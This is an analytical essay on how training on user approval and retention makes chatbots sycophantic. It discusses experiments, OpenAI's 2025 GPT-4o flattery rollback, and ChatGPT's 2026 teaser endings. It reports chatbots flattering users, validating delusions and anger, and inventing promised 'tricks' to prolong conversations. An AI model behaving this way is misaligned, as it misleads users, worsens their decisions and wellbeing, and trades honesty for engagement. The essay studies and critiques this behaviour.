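People may resist flattery when they recognize it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked people to read a chatbot's conversation with another user and rate the chatbot. They found that perceived sycophancy has three parts: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. The table shows how each part correlated with trust and readers' intention to use the chatbot, in samples of 291 and 295 people.

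| Perceived trait | Correlation with trust | Correlation with intention to use |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01 and 0.02 | 0.01 and 0.07 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26 and −0.34 | −0.18 and −0.23 |
| Excitement | 0.24 and 0.25 | 0.29 and 0.32 |

A reader who dislikes a chatbot may call it both fawning and untrustworthy, so these correlations don't show that obsequiousness causes distrust. Readers may also spot flattery more easily when somebody else receives it. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the endorsing chatbot as objective, fair or honest. PsyPost similarly reports that people tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

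Some users eventually notice the flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects accounts from ChatGPT users. Some decided the chatbot's feedback was meaningless because it would validate any position, and some lost motivation when they realized their confidence rested on flattery. Others valued the validation, including as emotional support. These accounts can't show how common each reaction is. But if users who discover the flattery tend to leave, they would do so long after it had drawn hearts and replies.

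Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered a trial that could help show whether people rate flattery lower once they know the correct answer. They planned for 800 people to answer multiple-choice questions, see a chatbot's answer that agrees or disagrees with theirs, and rate it out of five stars. Half would learn the correct answer before rating and half afterwards. A user who taps a heart usually hasn't found out whether the response was right, while one who returns a week later may have. If people give flattering errors lower ratings once they know the truth, delayed labels should reward flattery less than hearts do, at least where users find out that they were wrong. The registration predates the results.

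### Warm tone and agreement

Warmth and agreement often occur together, but experiments can separate them. In one of the Reddit experiments, Cheng and colleagues gave 804 people a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the poster's behaviour, in either a warm, human-like tone or a neutral, machine-like one. Endorsement raised people's ratings and their stated likelihood of returning. Tone had no clear effect on either. Its only clear effect was that endorsement raised trust in the chatbot's integrity less when the tone was warm.

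This is good evidence that agreement matters more than tone when people read a single reply and say what they intend to do. It may not apply to immediate reactions. Meta's heart-trained chatbot became more cheerful and received more hearts, and a warm tone could easily prompt people to tap a heart without making them more likely to come back.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* (2026) that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Rehani and colleagues describe the increase in sycophancy as substantial, and as larger when users express vulnerability. In their own study, readers tended to see the chatbots they considered sycophantic as more empathetic, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.24.

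A reward model that favours a warm tone could therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic even if it scores agreement no higher, because the chatbot would agree more as it became warmer. An audit that edits responses one feature at a time would find a bonus for warmth and none for agreement, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the chatbot will stay honest.

### Whether flattery brings people back

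None of these experiments recorded whether people returned to a chatbot when they were free to stop using it. Cheng and colleagues write that sycophancy "drives engagement", but they measured this by asking people how likely they were to return with similar questions. Someone who rarely quarrels could answer sincerely and still not open the app for months.

In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 84.3% of the people given a chatbot completed all 12 conversations, and the dropout rate didn't differ clearly between versions. But the team paid a $10 bonus for finishing, and with roughly 350 people per version, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 8 percentage points or more. Naveed and Fain found no clear difference in conversation length either, with averages between 3.3 and 3.6 exchanges. Their participants had to complete a minimum number of exchanges, which probably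 kept the averages close together.

The three-week study is more informative about whether the appeal of flattery fades. Each week, the team asked people how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from friends and family. People leaned towards friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted. Both groups felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version, even though the chatbot remembered nothing between conversations. Mood after the conversations stayed flat or declined slightly. Three weeks of flattery evidently didn't put people off, though the study can't show whether they would have kept using the chatbot without being paid.

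The prediction by Zhu and colleagues that rewarding agreement would improve retention on Ash came from simulated conversations, so it can't fill this gap.

### A cause of engagement that is still the wrong target

These experiments support the causal claim that an agreeable response, compared with a neutral or critical one, makes many people more likely to approve of a chatbot and to say they will use it again. By contrast, Meta's "bye" received hearts mostly because users were already leaving. Removing all confounding from the training data should therefore shrink the bonus for farewells but leave much of the bonus for agreement.

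Users' approval is still a poor guide to whether a response helped them. In the live chats, people who talked to the endorsing chatbot were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right than those who talked to the disapproving one, and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Half of those who had received endorsement apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest. The disapproving chatbot may have caused some of this gap by persuading people to apologize when they had no reason to. This is less of a concern for the Reddit dilemmas, where the community had already judged the poster to be in the wrong.

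An agreeable chatbot can also do some good. Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to their ordinary, already sycophantic chatbot moved people's decisions away from their initial leanings by 0.22 standard deviations and made their answers to objective questions more accurate. Of 249 surveyed experts, 82% had expected conversations to push people further in the direction they already leaned. A more sycophantic version of the chatbot barely moved people away from their initial leanings. In these tasks, the extra flattery seems to have deprived people of useful information without making their choices more extreme than if they had decided alone.

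In personal quarrels, agreement that the facts don't support seems to earn users' approval while leaving them worse off. The evidence that it earns approval is strong, but these experiments didn't test whether it also makes users more likely to return.

For example, a user might refuse to speak at her sister's wedding after an argument, then ask the chatbot whether she was right. If it says yes, she sends a heart. If it asks how her sister might have seen the argument, she closes the app in irritation but calls her sister that evening. The log doesn't include the call, so more data of this kind would make the reward model favor the flattering response more strongly.

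## Two episodes in ChatGPT: flattery in 2025, teaser endings in 2026

The experiments on flattery did not measure whether people return to a chatbot that flatters them. OpenAI apparently had some evidence on this in April 2025, when it tested a very flattering version of ChatGPT on a sample of users. It then released that version to everyone and withdrew it within days. In March 2026, users complained because ChatGPT had begun to end its answers with hints about information it hadn't given yet.

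A chatbot can pick up such habits in three ways. The developer may train it against a reward model that has learned from user signals, which changes the chatbot's weights. The developer may run an A/B test between finished versions and release the one with the best metrics, along with any bad habits it has. Or the developer may edit the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation, which can change behaviour overnight without training. Each needs a different remedy. If the fault lies in the reward, rewording the system prompt may only hide the habit until the next round of training brings it back.

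### Four days in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise. Fortune reported that when one person wrote that they felt like both a god and a prophet, the chatbot called this incredibly powerful. Another user jokingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, and the chatbot said the idea had potential, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

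By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was not good enough. It edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began moving users back to an earlier version, which took about a day. The company said that, besides flattering people, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

### OpenAI's two explanations

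OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on 29 April, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, and the model shifted towards supportive but insincere answers. OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting and using feedback.

In its longer post of 2 May, OpenAI explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down. It believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and so probably amplified the shift. It also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but has no evidence that memory does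 so in general.

OpenAI gives no figures, but an invented example shows how such changes can add up. Suppose that 10% of the base policy's responses are flattering and that these score 0.35 points below the others on the total reward. Each of three changes to training raises their relative score by 0.15. With the exponential weight and $\beta = 6$, the shares of flattering responses are as follows.

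| Changes included | Score of flattering responses, relative to the rest | Flattering responses after optimization |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.35 | 1.3% |
| One | −0.20 | 3.2% |
| Two | −0.05 | 7.6% |
| All three | +0.10 | 17% |

A team that tested each change separately would see flattery rise from about 1% to 3% of responses, which is easy to miss among improvements. With the changes combined, one response in six would contain flattery.

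This account fits the theory of how optimization amplifies a slightly favoured feature, and OpenAI should know what it changed. But the company calls the account an early assessment and has not published a comparison with the same model retrained without the thumbs reward. The posts also leave it unclear what was new. The first describes thumbs up and thumbs down as a normal part of training, while the second says this update added a reward based on them. Earlier versions may have used the same feedback in some other way.

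The updated model did well in OpenAI's offline tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

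The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. The measures OpenAI lists for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn thumbs up is likely to do well on a test that counts them, even if it earns them by flattering people. The testers' impressions were the only check that did not rely on users' approval or on tests designed for other problems.

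### What employees told the New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymously. They report that engineers produced many candidates for the April update and kept a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, and that a version known internally as HH did best in the A/B test. The table separates what OpenAI has stated from what the newspaper reported.

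| Point | OpenAI's posts | The newspaper's report |
|---|---|---|
| Cause in training | A new thumbs reward and other changes weakened the primary reward signal | Teams found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked |
| A/B test | The few users who tried it seemed to like it | Users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return daily (four employees) |
| Testers' doubts | The behaviour felt slightly off | HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users (a member of the team responsible for tone) |
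| Discussion of sycophancy | Hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it | The same team opened a Slack channel to discuss it (three employees) |
| Version restored | An earlier one with more balanced behaviour | GG, from late March, which was also sycophantic |

The claim about daily returns is the most important addition, because OpenAI's posts mention only that users liked the model. It is the closest thing to public evidence that a flattering version of a major chatbot brought people back more often. The test was randomized, so the difference can't be explained by who was assigned to HH. But HH differed from the other candidates in memory, data and much else besides flattery, so the test can't show which change brought people back. The report doesn't say how large the difference was, and the test probably overstates HH's advantage, because the best of several candidates is usually ahead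 partly by luck.

If the employees are right, OpenAI's first proposed remedy may not be enough. A delayed label should discourage flattery only if flattery puts users off before the label is collected. HH did well on both thumbs and daily returns, so rewarding next-day returns would have pushed training in the same direction. Another version might have had better returns after a month, but OpenAI withdrew HH long before that could be measured.

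The A/B test and the public reaction could both be accurate, though they seem to conflict. A test that averages over users can show a gain even if a minority strongly dislikes the change, and people who post about ChatGPT are probably not typical users. Flattery may also be harder to notice within a single conversation. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant has less reason to doubt it until they see the same praise given to a plan for a soggy cereal café.

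The reporting also casts doubt on the idea that the April update created the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders had already received puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. After users complained about HH, Altman wrote that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI restored GG anyway to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it is unlikely to account for most of the nearly 50 mental health crises during ChatGPT conversations that the newspaper found. The new thumbs reward may explain why HH was worse than GG, but GG's flattery needs another explanation.

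### How A/B tests can select for retention

A/B tests can push a chatbot towards flattery even if no reward model is trained on return visits. A developer often changes its models and system prompts, and a change meant to fix one behaviour usually alters others. It tries each change on a sample of users and releases it only if the main measures do not fall. For a commercial product these are likely to include retention and usage, which are easier to count than helpfulness and more closely tied to revenue. More accurate answers would improve retention, but they are harder to produce than flattery, offers to continue or a reluctance to admit ignorance (an admission might send the user to a rival). Over many releases, the released versions would tend to have more of whatever keeps users.

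This resembles natural selection, with each change as a mutation. It also resembles a crude form of reinforcement learning in which the whole model gets a single reward of 1 or 0, and the developer keeps an update only if the reward is 1.

A rough calculation shows how slowly this works. Suppose that each proposed update makes the chatbot more or less flattering at random, and measure these changes in standard deviations. Suppose also that an update's effect on flattery has a correlation of 0.3 with its effect on measured returns, and that the developer keeps the half of all updates that raise returns. Each update that passes adds an average of

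$$0.3 \times 0.80 = 0.24$$

standard deviations of flattery, where 0.80 is the mean of the positive half of a bell curve. Averaged over all proposals, including the rejected ones, the gain is 0.12. After 50 proposals the expected increase is 6 standard deviations, but random variation of about 5 in either direction could hide it. After 200 it is 24, with random variation of about 10. Choosing the best of five candidates, as OpenAI may have done with its handful in April, adds only about 0.35 in one step.

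Selection by A/B test is therefore much weaker than reinforcement learning, which can use a separate score for each of a vast number of responses. It also can't favour a habit that no candidate has. In April 2025 the flattery most likely came from training, as OpenAI believes, and the A/B test then either failed to stop it or favoured it. The test could have failed to stop it simply because it didn't detect sycophancy. For the test to have favoured it, the other candidates would also need to have been less flattering than HH, and neither OpenAI nor the newspaper says whether they were.

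An A/B test avoids the confounding that misleads reward models. Meta's heart-trained chatbot learned to say "bye" because people who were already leaving gave hearts. In a randomized test, a farewell can improve the results only if it changes what users do. A useless or harmful trait can still spread if it comes with a useful one. For example, OpenAI kept GG's flattery to keep its better maths and coding. To avoid this, a developer has to test the trait separately, for instance by comparing two versions that differ only in how much they flatter.

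The people making these decisions cared about retention. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the newspaper that OpenAI began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023, which was controversial inside the company. The share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to treat personality problems, along with deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model first. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

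In August 2025, OpenAI began tuning ChatGPT to stop giving a yes or no when someone asks whether to end a relationship, according to 9to5Mac (2025). GPT-5 became the default model that month. It validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, but some people found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. On 15 August, Altman announced a change that he expected most users to like better. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025) describes the change as making GPT-5 warmer.

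OpenAI also began to measure harm by analysing a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which the newspaper put at 560,000 people. Another 0.15%, or about 1.2 million on the same basis, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Without a matching figure for GPT-4o, these numbers don't show whether the change of model helped, so outside comparisons are more useful. Common Sense Media, a charity that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A team at MIT also found improvements in simulated mental health crises, but the model still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

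The pressure to bring people back continued. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. One goal in the accompanying memo was to increase daily active users 5% by the end of the year. A developer that releases a less flattering model and then judges it by daily use may unintentionally select for flattery again.

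GPT-4o itself stayed in ChatGPT until OpenAI removed it on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) converted to about 100,000 people by assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put ChatGPT's daily users in the hundreds of millions, so the real number may have been several times higher. Many of these users protested the loss of a model they found warmer than its successors.

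It is hard to tell how much flattery remains. GPT-5.4-mini, the 2026 model that Naveed and Fain tested, agreed with users' stated views most of the time by default, which suggests that the milder form persists. According to the headline of TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, some users think the sycophancy is as bad as ever, but the writer's own five tests did not support this. Neither complaints nor five informal tests can settle the matter. It would be more useful to run one fixed set of prompts on every major version since GG and publish the results.

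### The hooks of March 2026

On 7 March 2026, people on Reddit were comparing a new kind of teaser ending in ChatGPT's answers. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes an answer about wolf cuts, a shaggy hairstyle, that ended by mentioning one very specific mistake stylists make that can ruin the cut. elDiarioAR's *¿ChatGPT te hace clickbait?* collected other endings, which promised the one thing doctors never think to check, or three better cars, one of them seriously undervalued.

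Accepting the offer could lead to another one. Večernji list's *Hrvat otkrio neobičnu promjenu na ChatGPT-u* describes a Croatian user who asked for a chicken stew recipe. ChatGPT told him that cooks have a trick to make stew last a day longer. He said yes, and in its next answer ChatGPT mentioned something that many people don't know and that makes stew taste much better.

Sometimes the chatbot had no information to withhold. One user quoted by elDiarioAR sent the same message several times to find out what the promised trick was, and got a different answer each time. The chatbot had probably generated the promise with no particular trick behind it, and made one up when asked. Another user wrote that in long conversations the hooks eventually promised things the chatbot had already explained.

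Some complaints were about follow-up offers that weren't teasers. TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions* describes ChatGPT fully explaining heart valve surgery, then listing other topics it could cover, such as survival rates and famous patients. Most of that list is a plain offer of further help, and someone facing the operation might want all of it. The remark that there were quite a few famous patients is closer to a hook.

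Users linked the endings to GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI released on 3 March. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) presents the model as an improvement in tone and conversational flow that directly reflects user feedback and reduces unnecessary dead ends. A "dead end" may mean a needless refusal. But if the training or instructions discouraged answers that gave the user no next step, that could also have produced the teaser endings. Many users suspected that OpenAI wanted longer conversations for its planned advertising. Večernji list states that the endings were a deliberate feature, but its evidence is mostly that they appeared at about the same time as the advertising trial.

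### Testing the models without a system prompt

A researcher about to join Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argued in *engagement bait is probably a system prompt phenomenon* that training did not cause the teasers. He asked various GPT-5 models, without a system prompt, how to rake a yard, a question that often drew a teaser on the ChatGPT website. None of the 450 answers contained one. He then gave eight models from three companies questions from a standard test set and had GPT-5-mini classify the 864 answers. It flagged three as teasers, but he read them and judged that none was. Plain offers to do related work were common, and the rate varied greatly between models.

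| Model | Answers | Plain offers of further help |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 6.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 126 | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 70.6% |

He also bases his case for the system prompt on timing. Several models on the website seemed to start writing teasers at the same time, and all seemed to stop at the same time. He could still get a teaser about raking on 16 March but not on 17 March. A change in a shared prompt would easily explain this, whereas training would have had to change several models at the same moment. He calls his start date speculative because it relies on when people posted complaints.

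OpenAI's only explanation appears to be one sentence in ChatGPT's release notes. On 16 March, OpenAI (2026) announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that "reduces teaser-style phrasing in responses", with examples such as "You'll never believe…". The date matches when the teasers disappeared, but OpenAI didn't give a cause in the note or specify whether the update changed the model or its prompt. elDiario.es, the Spanish newspaper behind the elDiarioAR article, had asked OpenAI about the behaviour and received no reply.

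### A prompt can bring out a trained habit

The models wrote no teasers in 450 answers in these tests. This is strong evidence that they seldom write teasers without a system prompt, and the true rate is unlikely to exceed 0.7%. It is much weaker evidence that training played no part, because a prompt can make a very rare behaviour common.

Suppose that a system prompt multiplies the odds of a teaser by 1,000. Without the prompt, one model writes a teaser in 1 of 1,000 answers and another in 1 of 100,000, because its training never favoured them. With the prompt, the first model writes teasers in about 50% of its answers and the second in about 1%. A test of 450 answers without the prompt would probably find no teasers from either model, since even the first has a 64% chance of producing none. The test would then miss a difference in training that would be obvious on the website, where the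 prompt is used. The person who ran the test accepts that some property acquired in reinforcement learning may have made the behaviour easy to trigger.

The teasers' quick disappearance in 2026 doesn't settle whether training or the system prompt caused them, either. In April 2025, OpenAI used a new system prompt to suppress flattery that it attributed to training. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, suspects that the fix included deleting an instruction to match the user's "vibe", though OpenAI has not confirmed this. If so, training had made the model prone to flattery and the prompt had encouraged it. The teasers could have had the same two causes, in which case deleting a line from the prompt would have been enough to stop them.

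The results also depend on how a teaser is defined. OpenAI's examples of teaser-style phrasing include answers that continue with "If you want…", which the test would mostly have counted as plain offers. By this broader definition, GPT-5.4 mini might have shown the behaviour in most of its answers without any prompt, which would mean the habit came from training. The test gives evidence against such a habit in GPT-5.3 Instant, the model that users blamed. GPT-5.3 Chat, which appears to be the version of that model available to software developers, made plain offers about as often as Anthropic's models did.

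Even if the model learned to make offers in training, it need not have learned this from engagement labels. It could also have learned it from example answers written by people, or from annotators who like being offered more help. Meta's heart reward halved the number of closing questions, so a reward based on thumbs up might discourage offers too. A label for whether the user replies would encourage them, but nothing in OpenAI's statements suggests that the company trains on one.

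An A/B test could have contributed to this episode too, because developers can test prompts as easily as models. Jessie's "one more thing" kept people writing after they had said goodbye. If a similar prompt raised the number of messages in a test of ChatGPT, and the company judged prompts by that number, it would have adopted teasers without training the model to produce them. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI ran such a test.

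Suppressing one kind of closing line may also cause another to appear. On 11 March, PCWorld's *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit* (2026) praised the chatbot for no longer ending its answers with questions, while other users were complaining about teasers. One writer's impression is weak evidence, but an instruction to stop asking questions could have caused both the missing questions and the teasers, since a line like "there's one mistake that ruins it" invites a reply without asking for one. This would be similar to the bias substitution that Lamparth and colleagues found in training, but caused by a prompt.

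The system prompt is probably the immediate cause of the teasers. OpenAI could test whether training contributed by running its early March prompt on GPT-5.3 Instant and on other companies' models. If all of them wrote teasers, the wording alone would be enough to cause them. If only OpenAI's models did, the prompt would have brought out a tendency specific to OpenAI's training, and running it on older OpenAI models would help show when that tendency began. OpenAI has since changed the models too, or at least how they behave in ChatGPT. When GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant in May 2026, OpenAI's release notes listed fewer unnecessary follow-up questions as an expected improvement but gave no figures.

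## Separating use that people endorse from use they regret

The HH version of ChatGPT apparently brought people back more often, and its flattery may have been the reason. If so, a reward model that favoured flattery would correctly predict that it brings people back. Training on that reward model could still make the chatbot worse for them, because people sometimes go back to things they would rather use less.

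People endorse their use of a chatbot if, on reflection, they are glad of it, and regret it if they wish it hadn't happened. Suppose Dana opens her chatbot at eleven at night to ask about a recipe and is still talking to it at one in the morning, now about an old boyfriend. The next day she may be pleased that she talked it through, or tired and annoyed with herself, but the log contains the same messages in both cases.

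### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which makes them worse off because it treats what they do as evidence of what they want. The paper compares the platform to a host who keeps refilling a bowl of potato chips because a guest keeps eating them.

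In their model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the latest item, which for a chatbot could be one response. With probability $p$, it makes the user go on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. While it is still interested, the reflective self gets an average value $\bar{v}$ from each item. It gives up $W$, the value of doing something else with the time. After each item, it stays interested with probability $q$. It also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing what a visit is usually like.

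A visit first lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, until the reflective self has had enough, and each of these items is worth $\bar{v}-W$. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, each of which costs $W$ and gives nothing. The expected length $T$ and value $S$ of a visit are therefore

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

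If the value is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and both are zero.

Suppose $W = 1$, $\bar{v} = 2$ and $q = 0.8$, so Dana wants five responses per visit on average. The developer then adds hooks that change only $p$.

| Chance that a response hooks her ($p$) | Responses she wants | Responses she doesn't want | Conversation length | Value of the visit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
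| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | | | She stays away | 0 |

As long as Dana keeps opening the app, a higher $p$ makes her conversations longer. She doesn't want the extra responses, so the value of her visits falls, but she stops coming only when it drops below zero. Her conversations are therefore longest when a visit has zero value to her, which Kleinberg and colleagues prove for any values of $q$, $W$ and $\bar{v}$ with $\bar{v}$ above $W$. A developer who watched conversation length would see it double, then lose Dana after a slight further increase in hooks.

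The result assumes that hooks add no value. But a trait such as wit might both prolong a conversation and make its responses more valuable. If $\bar{v} = 2 + p$, Dana would be best off at a $p$ of about 0.55, where she would stay for 6.2 responses but would have preferred five. Conversation length would still peak at about 14.5 responses, where a visit would again be worth nothing to her.

In this model, returning is better evidence than staying that people endorse their use, because the reflective self decides whether to return. But it is a crude signal, since Dana opens the app whether a visit is worth 5 to her or 2. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people differ in what else they could be doing, and those with better alternatives leave first. Longer sessions combined with fewer active users would therefore be a warning sign.

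People can also regret return visits if some of the model's assumptions fail. Kleinberg and colleagues note that media embedded in other sites can draw people in before their reflective self can refuse, and a notification from a companion chatbot could do the same. The model assumes that Dana knows what a visit is worth to her, but flattery could raise her estimate without making the visit more valuable. It also leaves out that past use can make a person want more.

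### Two features with the same gain in retention

Suppose a developer tests two features that each raise retention from 20% to 22%. One reminds people of tasks they left unfinished, and the other ends each session with a teaser about the next one. People endorse 80% of the use that the reminders add, but only 30% of the use that the teasers add.

| Percentage points of retention | Reminders | Teasers |
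|---|---|---|
| Added use | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Endorsed | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Regretted | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Endorsed minus regretted | +1.2 | −0.8 |

The two features would score equally in an A/B test on retention, and a reward model trained perfectly on return visits would favour both. The subtraction assumes that a regretted visit does as much harm as an endorsed one does good. In the model this holds when $\bar{v}$ is twice $W$, as in Dana's case. If regretted visits counted double, the reminders would score +0.8 and the teasers −2.2.

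The developer can't tell which individual visits a feature added, so it has to survey returning users in each version and compare the results. If 70% of returning users endorse their use without either feature, 70.9% would endorse it with the reminders and 66.4% with the teasers. Reliably detecting the difference between reminders and teasers takes about 1,700 answers per version. If 22% of users return and 5% of those answer the survey, the developer needs about 150,000 users per version.

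### Asking at the end of a session

A developer can ask people whether their time was well spent. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 Twitter users a similar question. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They then asked whether the person wanted to see more tweets like each one.

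Engagement was a weak guide to what people said they wanted. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, but participants rated the tweets it chose only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest tweets. These tweets also expressed much more anger, and participants rated the political ones 0.18 standard deviations lower.

Stated preferences also correlate with spurious features. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by participants' answers, the result was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a larger pool might have included more tweets from civil opponents. Still, a chatbot optimized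 for endorsement could learn to agree with people, much as one optimized for hearts could.

A chat can also directly influence how people answer the survey. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who had just heard that they were in the right rated the chatbot higher, and they would probably also say the conversation had been worthwhile. If the teasers in the example above also flattered people, and about one in seven of those who regretted their use said in the survey that they did not, the teasers would look as good as the reminders.

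Most people ignore surveys, and those who answer may not be typical. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are glad of their session and 400 regret it. If 3% of the glad users and 1% of the regretful users answer, the developer gets 22 answers, and 82% of them are positive, although only 60% of users were glad. Phang and colleagues received 4,076 answers to a pop-up survey in ChatGPT and warn of this kind of selection. Their survey also appeared only on the website, although the voice mode they were studying had started on phones.

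Even a modest number of answers can be useful if the developer compares them with session length. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when hooks outlast interest ($p > q$), the value of a session eventually falls as sessions get longer. For example, with $W = 1$, $\bar{v} = 4$, $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0.9$, the average value peaks at 14 responses, and sessions of 40 leave people worse off. The same pattern in the answers, a rise followed by a fall, would suggest that people value the chatbot but find it hard to stop.

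### Asking again after days or weeks

The Decoder's *OpenAI says it doesn't want ChatGPT to become a social media time sink* reports OpenAI's view that the real test is whether people return and feel that they are making progress. A developer can count return visits, but it has to ask people whether they feel they are making progress, and their answers may depend on when it asks.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between liking, the pleasure a person gets from something, and wanting, the drive to have more of it. The researchers asked 2,028 British adults to chat with a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions differed in how strongly they sought a relationship, for example by joking, expressing emotion or claiming to have lived experience.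 The researchers controlled this with a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to or subtracted from the model's internal activations at a chosen strength.

After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and warmed to the others. They found the two equally helpful throughout. The first-session ratings therefore matched the direction of the later preference but greatly overstated its size.

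Wanting, which Kirk and colleagues measured by asking people each week how sad they felt when conversations ended, followed a different pattern. Sadness was 6 points higher and grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. These versions also made people 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, so a developer who tuned a chatbot for early ratings would end up close to the version that people were most attached to.

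The team found that 23.0% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. About 28% would be expected to show both changes if they were unrelated, since wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%. The randomized comparison is more informative. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern (p = 0.025, one-sided). This is modest evidence, partly because most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Participants also had to chat every weekday, so we can't tell from the trial whether they would have come back on their own.

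Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that chatbots need at least one optional mode that developers optimize for long-term well-being, and suggest measuring regret, clarity and progress towards goals some time after the conversation. They acknowledge that such feedback is sparse and hard to trace to particular responses. If the question appears inside the app, people who regretted their use enough to leave won't see it. Those who do see it may not remember the session, or may judge it by how things turned out. Delayed feedback may also still favor flattery, since people in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic version.

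### Limits that people set, and prices they would pay

Some measures rely on how people restrain themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest counting how many users turn on optional breaks. If that number grows while the platform raises engagement, the extra engagement is probably unwelcome. Breaks that a platform imposes are also informative, because someone who leaves as soon as a reminder appears was probably staying on impulse. OpenAI could study its own break reminders this way.

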